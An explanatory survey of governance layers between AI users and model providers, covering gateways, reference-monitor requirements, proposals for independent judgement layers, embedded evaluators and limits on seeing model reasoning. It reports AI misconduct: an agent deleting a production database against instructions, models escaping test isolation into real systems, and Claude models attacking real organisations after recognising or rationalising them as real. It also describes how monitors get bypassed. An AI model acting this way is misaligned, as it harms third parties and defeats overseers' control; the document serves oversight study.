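# Independent governance layers between users and AI model providers

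## What a governance layer is and where it can sit

A governance layer is software that sits between an AI model and the people or programs using it, where it inspects traffic in both directions and enforces rules on it. A customer, user or third party controls the layer, not the provider (the company that develops the model and serves it to others). A bank might use one to stop staff from pasting account numbers into a chatbot, or to keep an automated assistant from issuing refunds above a set amount.

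Most governance layers now in use are gateways that serve companies. A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes all its model calls. Researchers have also proposed layers that would answer to the public or to individual users, but those proposals remain mostly untested.

### The path of a call

Suppose an employee types a question into an internal help tool. The tool puts the question in a request to the provider's API, the interface that outside programs use to reach the model. The request contains the model's name, a secret key that identifies the account, and the text, which is usually a system prompt (standing instructions from the tool's developer) followed by the conversation so far. If the company runs a gateway, the request goes there first, and the gateway can refuse it, alter it or pass it on.

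The request then leaves the company's control and goes to the provider's own servers or to a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which sells access to models from several developers. The server checks the key and counts the request against the account's limits. It may also run the text through classifiers, which are smaller models that sort content into permitted and forbidden. The model then generates its answer, which classifiers may also check. The answer returns through the gateway, which can inspect it before the employee sees it.

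An agent is a program that makes many such calls in a row so that a model can pursue a task over several steps by acting on other systems. Its requests list the tools available, and the model can reply with a tool call, a structured request to run a program, query a database or send a message. The model only produces text, so nothing changes in other systems until the agent software carries out the tool call, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The software then puts the result into the next request, and the loop runs until the model returns a final answer. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likens the tool call to a system call, the fixed interface through which an ordinary program requests a file or a network connection from the operating system.

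A monitor can step in after an agent proposes a tool call and before the call runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this formally. Let $s_k$ be the current state of the environment and $t_k$ the proposed tool call. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state it would produce, $s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$. If the policy $\Pi$ returns "block" for that projected state, the monitor discards that state and sends the agent an explanation, so that the agent can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and the projected state becomes the real one.

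### Seven places for a rule

Along this path there are seven places where someone can enforce a rule, and control changes hands several times between them.

| Place | What a rule there acts on | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model's general tendencies | Provider |
| Provider's classifiers | Prompts and answers on the provider's servers | Provider, with some settings open to the customer |
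| Cloud host | Prompts and answers passing through the host | Host, with some settings open to the customer |
| Gateway | Calls between an organisation and any model | Customer, or a vendor it hires |
| Agent software | The loop itself: permissions, approvals, what enters the next request | Developer of the agent, then the customer who configures it |
| Tool boundary | Each proposed action | Customer, or the owner of the tool |
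| Network exit | Every connection leaving the machine | Whoever runs the machine, usually the customer |

Training makes a model likely to behave in certain ways but doesn't guarantee that it will. Customers who cannot retrain a model often write their rules into the system prompt instead, but this doesn't enforce them. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after receiving clear instructions to change nothing. An access rule on the database would have stopped the deletion regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

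The provider's classifiers and the cloud host are harder to generalize about because the companies have built different things. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares four vendors' documentation as of May 2026. Anthropic checks traffic on its own servers against its usage policy and returns refusals to the caller as a structured signal. OpenAI offers a free moderation classifier at a separate address, which the customer's program has to call before or after the main request. Amazon sells a configurable filtering layer. Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds in each of four harm categories, but they cannot change its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information. Google also runs its own classifier for suspected abuse images on pictures sent to the Anthropic models it hosts, separately from Anthropic's filtering, so a single request can be subject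 to two companies' rules before any customer's rule applies.

Further along the path, customers have to do more themselves. Ansari found that only OpenAI, of the four vendors, supplies a ready-made sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's tools. The other three mostly publish guidance and leave customers to build their own.

A rule covers much less at the tool boundary than at the network exit. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the tool boundary sees only the actions an agent declares, and proposes a monitor at the host machine's input and output instead, where every channel has to pass. Experiments by Li and colleagues on three coding agents support this. Access checks sat inside individual tools and did not cover the whole process, so an agent could use one tool to complete an action that another had refused.

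Wherever the layer sits, its work divides into three parts, a division Baracaldo borrows from older access-control systems. An enforcement point intercepts the request and carries out the decision, a policy engine makes the decision, and a separate store holds the rules. Different parties can control these parts. For example, a regulator could write the rules and a vendor could run the engine, while the enforcement point runs on the customer's own server. The independence of each part therefore has to be assessed separately.

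### Four questions about independence

Four narrower questions are more useful: who writes the rules, who runs the software, who can switch it off, and who can read its log. The table applies them to a provider's built-in filter, a gateway that a company runs for itself, a gateway from a hired vendor, and a layer under public mandate, which so far exists only as a proposal.

| | Provider's filter | Company's own gateway | Hired vendor's gateway | Publicly mandated layer |
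|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Provider; customer adjusts some thresholds | Company | Company, within what the product can express | Public authorities |
| Who runs the software | Provider | Company | Vendor, or the company using the vendor's code | A body outside the operator, not yet specified |
| Who can switch it off | Provider | Company | Company or vendor | Not the operator; otherwise unsettled |
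| Who can read the log | Provider; customer in part | Company | Company, and the vendor if it hosts the log | Outside authorities |

No column has a simple yes or no answer. Even the provider's filter gives the customer some control and some records. Besides the adjustable thresholds, Ansari reports that Google can log requests and responses for other developers' models in a database table the customer owns, if the customer uses a regional server. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content. These concessions matter, but the provider can withdraw them.

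For a company's own gateway, the answers to all four questions favour the company, so the gateway is independent of the provider but not of the company. It gives no outside protection to a member of the public whom the company's chatbot misleads. Nor is it fully independent of the provider. Many gateways use a guard model, which classifies prompts, answers or actions as permitted or not, and if that model runs on somebody else's API, part of the gateway's software does too. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring legal compliance, treats reliance on outside API calls as a structural dependency to avoid. The company can also use its gateway to block any call, but it cannot make the provider answer one. According to Ansari, Anthropic's usage policy allows it to throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access.

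*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts a split of this kind. The provider's safeguards remain the first boundary, but the deployer, which in EU law is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, has the final say on specific business actions. Authority can therefore be divided by type of decision as well as by place.

Hiring a vendor brings expertise and some independence from the model provider, but much less independence from the customer. One example is the AI Gateway from the networking company F5, which the trade publication SC Media describes in an account based on F5's own claims. The product sits between users and agents on one side and models, tools and data on the other. Separate functions handle model calls, tool calls and the content of prompts and responses, all under a common set of policies. F5 is an outsider to the provider, but the customer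 pays F5 and can replace it, so F5 has little reason to insist on a rule the customer wants relaxed.

The fullest sketch of a public governance layer is Sawaf's *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (2026), which places a judgement layer in the channel between a model and its user interface. The operator of the AI system could not produce, host or maintain the layer. States would write its substantive rules on their citizens' behalf, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. Sawaf leaves open which bodies would run it and how they would coordinate across borders, excludes models that run locally, and reports no test of the design. Current law also offers little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluating models, of which 90 record self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with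 some allowing either. Letting an outsider into live traffic would be a considerably bigger step for a provider than letting one review test results.

The four questions leave out funding, which can undermine good answers to all of them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) offers draft terms for an independent body that would judge organisations' answers about who controls their AI. Backers would commit two years of money before the body published its first judgement, and no backer would see a judgement early unless it was the organisation being judged. These funding terms would also suit a body that regulated organisations or sat in the traffic between users and providers, though this one would do neither.

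### The reference monitor

A fully independent layer can still fail to stop anything. Security engineers have a much older standard for judging whether a layer can stop what it should. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel convened by the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locks and guards dealt with intruders, but the panel worried about a user with legitimate access who writes a hostile program.

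Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might reach along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "execute" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

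- **Always invoked.** No access goes around the check. If the designers exempt some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- **Tamper-proof.** The programs under control cannot alter the mechanism.
- **Small enough to verify.** People can analyse and test it completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

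Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

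The same test is now commonly used to argue against relying on a model to police itself. The Next Web's opinion article *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* argues that the model fails all three requirements because text it reads can override its instructions, it cannot reliably act as a gate, and nobody can inspect billions of parameters the way one inspects a small program. Li and colleagues likewise find that rules in a prompt meet none of the requirements. They rate checks outside the model higher, but warn that such a check holds only for the path it covers.

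The Next Web's article omits that warning and claims that an outside layer is always invoked because nothing reaches a real resource without passing through it. That is true only if the surrounding network blocks every other route to the resource, which installing a gateway does not do.

A gateway's own design can make it tamper-proof, if it runs on a separate machine where neither users nor agents can edit the rules. Whether it is small enough to verify depends on what it contains. A short program that applies fixed rules can be, but a guard model is as opaque as the model it guards. A gateway meets the requirement of always being invoked only if no other route to the model exists. Other routes include a chatbot account on an employee's phone, a second API key in a developer's files, and a router (an intermediary service that forwards calls to several providers). A model running on a laptop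 bypasses both the provider and the gateway. For agents, the requirement also covers tools, since guarding one path to the customer database achieves little if the agent can also reach it through an unguarded one.

Closing the other routes mostly requires credentials and network rules. A company can keep its provider keys inside the gateway and block direct connections to providers at the network exit. For tools, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes target systems that accept only the broker's credentials, so an agent can't use them by going around the broker. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the monitor can approve a web request and then add the credential itself, so the agent never needs to hold the credential.

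How far any of this succeeds has to be tested, and people overestimate it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a proxy for tool calls that is said to satisfy all three of Anderson's requirements, but the claim that it is always invoked assumes a deployment in which the proxy is the only path to the tool server. *Governed MCP* (2026) builds the check into an operating system's kernel. Its author first claimed to mediate all 123 paths, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test found 59 paths from agents to the system, of which 43 passed through a check. The author could list the paths from the source code of a single operating system, whereas a company would first have to find out which AI accounts its staff already use.

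## The argument for taking judgement out of the provider's hands

A provider could build a check that meets all three of Anderson's requirements and run it itself. Sawaf argues that this would still not be governance, even if the check caught every harmful answer, because the company would be judging its own product. His paper, a preprint that Sawaf submitted to the journal *AI and Ethics* in May 2026, is a conceptual argument in four steps:

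1. Governing takes two parties, so a company that judges itself is not governing itself.
2. Every safeguard now in use depends on the provider's cooperation.
3. Providers' cooperation becomes less reliable as the possible harm grows.
4. A model works too fast for periodic inspection, so oversight has to act while the model runs.

He concludes that someone other than the provider must judge what the model does, which is the purpose of his judgement layer.

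### Why a party cannot judge itself

Sawaf classes governing with refereeing, licensing, auditing and deciding court cases, where a verdict counts only because it comes from someone other than the party being judged. If a football team officiated its own match, he writes, nobody would be refereeing. He considers the objection that many activities still work when done to oneself, since a self-driving car still drives. But a car moves its passengers whoever steers, whereas a licence that drivers issue to themselves is worthless as a licence.

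The argument so far depends partly on how "governance" is defined. A provider could concede that its filters are not governance and keep using them if they worked. Sawaf also argues that a check is reliable if the checker is plainly separate from what it measures, as a thermostat is from a room, or if the two fail independently. A model that grades its own answers meets neither condition, because whatever distorts the answers can distort the grading too.

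This argument works well against methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback on its own outputs using a written set of principles. It works less well against a provider's classifier, a separate model that can catch the main model's mistakes. Outside ownership also does not guarantee independent errors. A vendor's gateway may use a guard model built on the same underlying model as the one it checks, and both may then miss the same attack.

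Sawaf's argument about verification is stronger. He grants that a provider's internal checks could be faster and more accurate than anything an outsider could build. But outsiders would still have only the provider's word that the checks work, just as shareholders would have little reason to trust an audit by a company employee, however skilled.

### Whether every safeguard rests on cooperation

The companies' safety frameworks fit his second step easily. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out what each company will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. But the company sets that level, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also overrule staff who object. Sawaf cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI went ahead with a plan to allow adult content for age-verified users after its safety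 staff had warned about it.

He makes the same objection to regulation. The EU's AI Act regulates a system through its provider's reports, so in his view it works only as far as the provider cooperates. Stricter penalties would not help, because they would not let regulators see the system as it runs. He also rejects a proposal by the economist Roland Fryer, under which regulators would offer AI companies a menu of regulatory burdens and learn about their risks from what they chose. A company could refuse to choose, and it cannot disclose a fault it has not found.

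Here Sawaf treats voluntary cooperation and compliance with the law as the same thing. His main example is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asked developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. No provider paused. But companies can be fined or lose access to a market for ignoring a legal duty, and they faced no such penalty for ignoring the letter, so its failure is weak evidence about law. His narrower complaint that regulators see too little still stands, but giving them more access could also address it.

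The third step includes a test for governance frameworks. Sawaf arranges threats on a spectrum from harm to a single user, through deliberate misuse, to systems that take serious actions nobody has authorised. A framework passes only if it holds across the whole spectrum at once, and he finds that no current framework does.

Sawaf's own proposal would also struggle with this test. The middle of his spectrum includes malicious model design and evasion of national rules. Locally run models are an obvious way to do both, and his layer would not cover them. An all-or-nothing test also can't show which of several imperfect safeguards is worth having. For example, a bank would want a filter that stops half of all fraud attempts, even though it fails his test.

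### What the precedents support

Sawaf names five fields that have already learned to separate the judge from the judged:

- Courts do not answer to the governments whose conduct they review.
- Auditors cannot be employees of the companies they audit, a principle that the United States wrote into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after earlier arrangements had failed.
- Under the Basel III banking rules, independent supervisors determine whether a bank holds enough capital.
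- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates clinical-trial data itself, and drug makers cannot approve their own products.
- Outside bodies license doctors, lawyers and engineers.

He insists that these are instances of one principle and not mere analogies. They make a strong case for separating judgement from the provider, but a much weaker one for placing a layer between providers and users. Bank supervisors examine a bank's books but do not approve each payment. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but it does not review every prescription. The closer equivalents for AI would be inspectors with inside access, or approval of a model before its release.

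Sawaf sees the difference and explains it by speed. Courts rule after the event and auditors visit once a quarter or once a year, which is enough to oversee people, but a model works faster. This is a reasonable argument for acting at runtime, but courts and auditors are not precedents for that, so this part of the design needs its own evidence.

Outside judges can also fail, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were separate from the companies they rated, but they still produced badly wrong ratings. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post, points out that the rated companies paid for the ratings and supplied much of the information behind them, while regulators treated the results as independent judgement.

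### Testing the proposed layer

Sawaf wants the layer to have access to prompts before the model receives them, and to answers and actions before they reach a user or take effect. He also wants it to be able to incorporate public rules over time, through a channel the operator does not control. He presents this design as a way to combine independence with the deep access that serious oversight needs.

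Sawaf agrees with defenders of internal oversight that an overseer needs access to the model's reasoning, but the design does not yet provide that access. A layer in the channel reads only the model's inputs and outputs. He leaves the technical solution to a companion paper.

The layer would also depend on the provider. It can judge only the traffic that the provider sends through it, and a provider that disliked its decisions could withdraw the model or serve users by another route. A law could forbid that, but the layer would then depend on legally compelling the provider, which Sawaf considers inadequate in the case of the AI Act. He might reply that a regulator watching in real time can catch evasion sooner. That may be true, but he has no experiment to support it.

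*The Sentinel System*, a preprint about a similar outside supervisor, does report a test, in which a supervisor that evaluated an agent's actions one at a time could classify each correctly and still miss a gradual escalation. A version that accumulated risk over the sequence detected the escalation early enough to intervene. This helps show how a layer should judge, but it doesn't show that an independent body could run one on a provider's live traffic.

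Another problem is that outside inspection could show whether the layer had followed its rules, but not whether those rules, which governments would write, were good. A government that censors newspapers could use the layer to censor every conversation with a chatbot. The proposal would move power from companies to governments but specifies no restraint on how governments use it.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, shows how hard it is to set up a judge without involving an interested party. One of its founding members concedes in Just Security that Meta came up with the idea and chose many of the first members, though the board now recruits its own. The same writer would prefer several overlapping bodies, including watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users, to counterbalance states as well as companies. That would spread power more widely,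 but it would be difficult to build into a single layer that has to reach a verdict before the user gets an answer.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A case from June 2026 supports Sawaf's point about verification. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model with extra restrictions. Some restrictions were visible. Requests about hacking or biology went to a weaker model, and the user saw a notice. But Willison pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that users would not see the limits on requests about building frontier AI models, such as the design of large training systems. Anthropic said so in the original text of the system card, the document in which it describes the model and its safety tests.

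The model would still answer such a request, but less well. The card listed three possible methods, quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (changes to the model's internal activity that push its output in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small part of the model. All three operate on the provider's side. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

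Researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser quoted by Goldman, called the policy "secret sabotage". Others complained that Anthropic was keeping for itself a use of the model that it denied to competitors. The company reversed course almost at once, telling *WIRED* that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a longer statement in which Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. The company said a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests, which had let it release the model sooner.

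Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now describes the replacement, a revision recorded in its changelog for June 11. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, and the user sees which model answered. By default, programs that call the API get a refusal with a reason.

Anthropic had described the limits in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but users could not tell whether a limit had affected their own answers. Goldman also mentions an earlier dispute in which developers said Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse. That complaint comes closer to a provider changing its rules unseen, though it is based on the developers' impressions.

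A governance layer would probably not have exposed the Fable limits. A gateway can record questions and answers, but a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary poor one, and the limits would have affected only 0.03% of traffic. A customer could have sent the same test questions every week and compared the scores, but this would have revealed the limits only if some questions were about training large models. Outsiders learned of the policy by reading about it, and public criticism ended it.

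Anthropic's explanation also raises a difficulty for Sawaf. Attackers could learn from the same information that lets outsiders inspect the layer's decisions. Whoever runs a public layer would also have to decide how much to reveal, and might be tempted to make the same choice as Anthropic.

### The July 2026 incidents

The following month's events were much more serious. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, traces the incident to two months earlier, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission.

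The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected in total. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

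The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and extracted credentials and several hundred rows of data. It recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model had considered that this might be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
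- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. At that point the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* at the start of September that both companies had paused some of their training over the summer, Anthropic for several weeks and OpenAI for two. Each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. Anthropic later assessed the incidents more harshly and acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

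These incidents strengthen the case for outside checks on developers, because Anthropic's tests missed the problem, its staff did not notice the break-ins for months, and its first assessment of itself was milder than its second. But they do not support adding a layer to customers' traffic, because no customer was involved. The models ran in test environments, and their connections to the outside world did not pass through a company gateway or a user interface. Anthropic had also switched off its usual classifiers to measure what the models could do without them, and testers would have had the same reason to leave out Sawaf's layer.

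The relevant safeguard was a control at the network exit. OpenAI's models defeated the isolation, while Anthropic's test had an open exit that nobody had checked. Involving an outside firm did not help, because Irregular shared the mistake. Tests run by public bodies can go wrong too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and then reported that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

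### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies responded by promising a different form of outside judgement. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month the two firms and four others signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

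These embedded evaluators are close to the opposite of Sawaf's layer. They can examine training data, internal tests and incident records, and question staff, but they do not intercept traffic between users and the model and cannot block an answer. They could investigate something like the July incidents, which a customer's gateway would never detect. They also match his precedents better than his design does. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect.

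The first appointment raised a conflict of interest. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and is paying it directly. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators responded with an open letter arguing that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review.

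The next dispute was over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

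The agreements that followed differ considerably. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, had moved into its offices. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these agreements, based on Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

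| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged legal exchanges or, as a rule, model architecture | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
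| Limits on publishing | No veto; Anthropic can redact categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it redacted too much | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic's terms come fairly close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's do not yet match Altman's pledge. thezvi notes that the evaluators get no access to OpenAI's internal chat and that none of the four projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run, a narrower assessment than it had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what outsiders may examine. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement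 with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says they also support its commitments under the White House document.

Employees may also become reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on candid conversations with staff have reason to worry.

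Outsiders with partial access have nevertheless produced useful criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks in October attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Yet OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's (2026) June evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

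Such teams have limited time and staff. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison with banks is unfavourable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Bank examiners also have a regulator's authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. METR can publish a finding that a model is unsafe, but Anthropic still decides whether to release it.

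## What the layer can and cannot see

A governance layer has access only to the traffic that passes through it, whereas evaluators inside a provider can question staff and read incident records. That traffic is enough to enforce some rules completely, but the evidence needed to enforce others stays on the provider's servers or in the systems that an agent acts on.

### What passes through in plain text

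Software normally encrypts its calls to a model, but a gateway sits at the end of one encrypted connection and the start of another. It decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again for the provider, then does the same with the response on the way back. In between it holds the full text, which makes rules like these checkable:

| What the gateway can read | A rule it could check |
|---|---|
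| Caller's identity and key | Only the finance team may use this tool |
| Model name and settings | Staff may use only approved models |
| System prompt | The approved instructions are present and unaltered |
| User's prompt | No card numbers or passwords leave the company |
| Retrieved documents | No document goes to a user who lacks permission to read it |
| Model's answer | No answer contains another customer's address |
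| List of tools on offer | This agent may not have a tool that sends email |
| Tool calls and their arguments | No refund exceeds €500 |
| Token counts | Each team stays within its monthly budget |

(A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers bill by the number of tokens.)

The layer can make some checks with near certainty, because a card number has a fixed format and a refund amount is a number. Other rules, such as a ban on bad medical advice, need judgement even when the layer can see the full text.

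A gateway can often identify who is making a request better than the provider can. The provider sees the company's key, which hundreds of employees may share, and perhaps a user identifier if the customer chooses to send one. A gateway can connect the request to the company's own login system. Traefik Labs' gateway, for example, counts tokens by user, team or key, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Triple Gate gains parallel safety pipelines, failover routing*, a product announcement. A gateway can identify users only if the application passes their identity along. If an internal tool uses one shared login for everyone, the gateway can't tell the tool's users apart either.

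The gateway can see retrieved documents only if the customer's own software looks them up and adds them to the prompt, in which case they pass through the gateway before reaching the model. When the provider runs the search, the model may have processed the documents before the gateway receives anything. The response may cite sources, but Ansari points out that the model generates those citations itself, so they don't prove which text it used.

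Conversation history can go missing in a similar way. OpenAI lets a program continue a conversation by sending only the new message and the identifier of the previous response. The only text the gateway receives might then be "now do the same for the others". Interpreting that message requires the gateway to keep its own copy of the earlier ones, and the company then has to protect this store of sensitive text.

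### Reasoning that the provider withholds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent may plan its next several actions in that text. The reasoning would be useful evidence for a governance layer, but the two largest commercial providers do not release the original text.

According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's API documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning. The caller can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Otherwise, on newer models, the reasoning field comes back empty. Either way, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the model is using tools, the caller has to send this copy back unchanged so that the model can continue where it stopped. The gateway therefore carries the full reasoning in both directions but cannot read it.

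OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning text. It includes a summary only if the caller asks for one, and may require the customer to verify its organisation first. It does report how many reasoning tokens the model used, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A gateway could use this count to notice that a routine question took 30,000 reasoning tokens, but not to find out why.

Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help either, because Anthropic can refuse such a request on several of its newer models and label the refusal "reasoning extraction".

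Providers have reasons for restricting access to raw reasoning. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI deletes stored reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or a less capable model, partly to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on another model's output. Raw reasoning can also contain harmful material or reveal a developer's private instructions, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns. These reasons concern what strangers might do with the text, but the restriction also applies to a customer's compliance team.

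AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. In 2025, Anthropic invited customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team, though it expected such cases to be rare. A rule that depended on reading Claude's full reasoning would have stopped working when the customer upgraded the model.

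A gateway that serves several providers has to handle all these differences. Vercel, which runs one, warns that turning reasoning on does not guarantee visible reasoning text. Ansari reports that Google shows a model's full thinking in its own console, but gives programs only a signed token that preserves the reasoning between calls.

Encrypted reasoning also limits what a gateway can change. If a gateway masks a customer's name in an old message halfway through a conversation, a request to Anthropic's newest models can fail, because they check whether anything before a piece of reasoning has changed. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI instead discards the affected reasoning and tells the caller why. A gateway can avoid both problems by masking the name the same way from the first message onwards, but it can't easily apply a new rule to a conversation already under way.

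It is hard to know how much the missing text would help. Ansari cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so a monitor could read every word and still be misled. But some models write down incriminating things. In the July incidents, it mattered a great deal that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and carried on. A summary might leave out the sentence that shows this, and the customer could not check.

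A company that needs a model's full reasoning can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, on its own machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, show their raw reasoning to whoever runs them. Running a model this way also removes the provider and its safeguards from the path between the user and the model.

### Activations and the silent-commitment study

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it produces each token. Monitors can sometimes find signs of an error in the activations that the written reasoning does not show. Ansari found no vendor that offers this kind of monitoring through its API, so a gateway in front of a commercial model cannot use it.

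*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) tested whether a model's activations give a warning before it settles on a wrong answer. The study began with six small models, but three could not follow the test instructions reliably. Two of the other three gave no warning.

One test asked the model to start with 8, double it, subtract 4, and multiply the result by the number of steps taken so far. The intended answer is 36. Ruddell then added a misleading definition of "step" that led to 48 instead, and measured how the activations changed while the model worked:

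- **Phi-3-mini**, from Microsoft, showed a sharp change at token 37 and settled on the wrong answer at token 94. The 57 tokens in between would take one to two seconds on a consumer graphics card, enough for an automatic check to step in.
- **Mistral-7B-Instruct** settled on the wrong answer at token 10, with no change beforehand.
- **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct** also gave no warning.

Phi-3's warning was much less reliable when the model picked tokens with some randomness, as is common in practice. The first result came from a setting in which the model always picks the most likely next token. With randomness, the detector found a warning in only 17 of 50 runs. The model locked in an answer in 48 of the 50 runs, 31 times without a warning.

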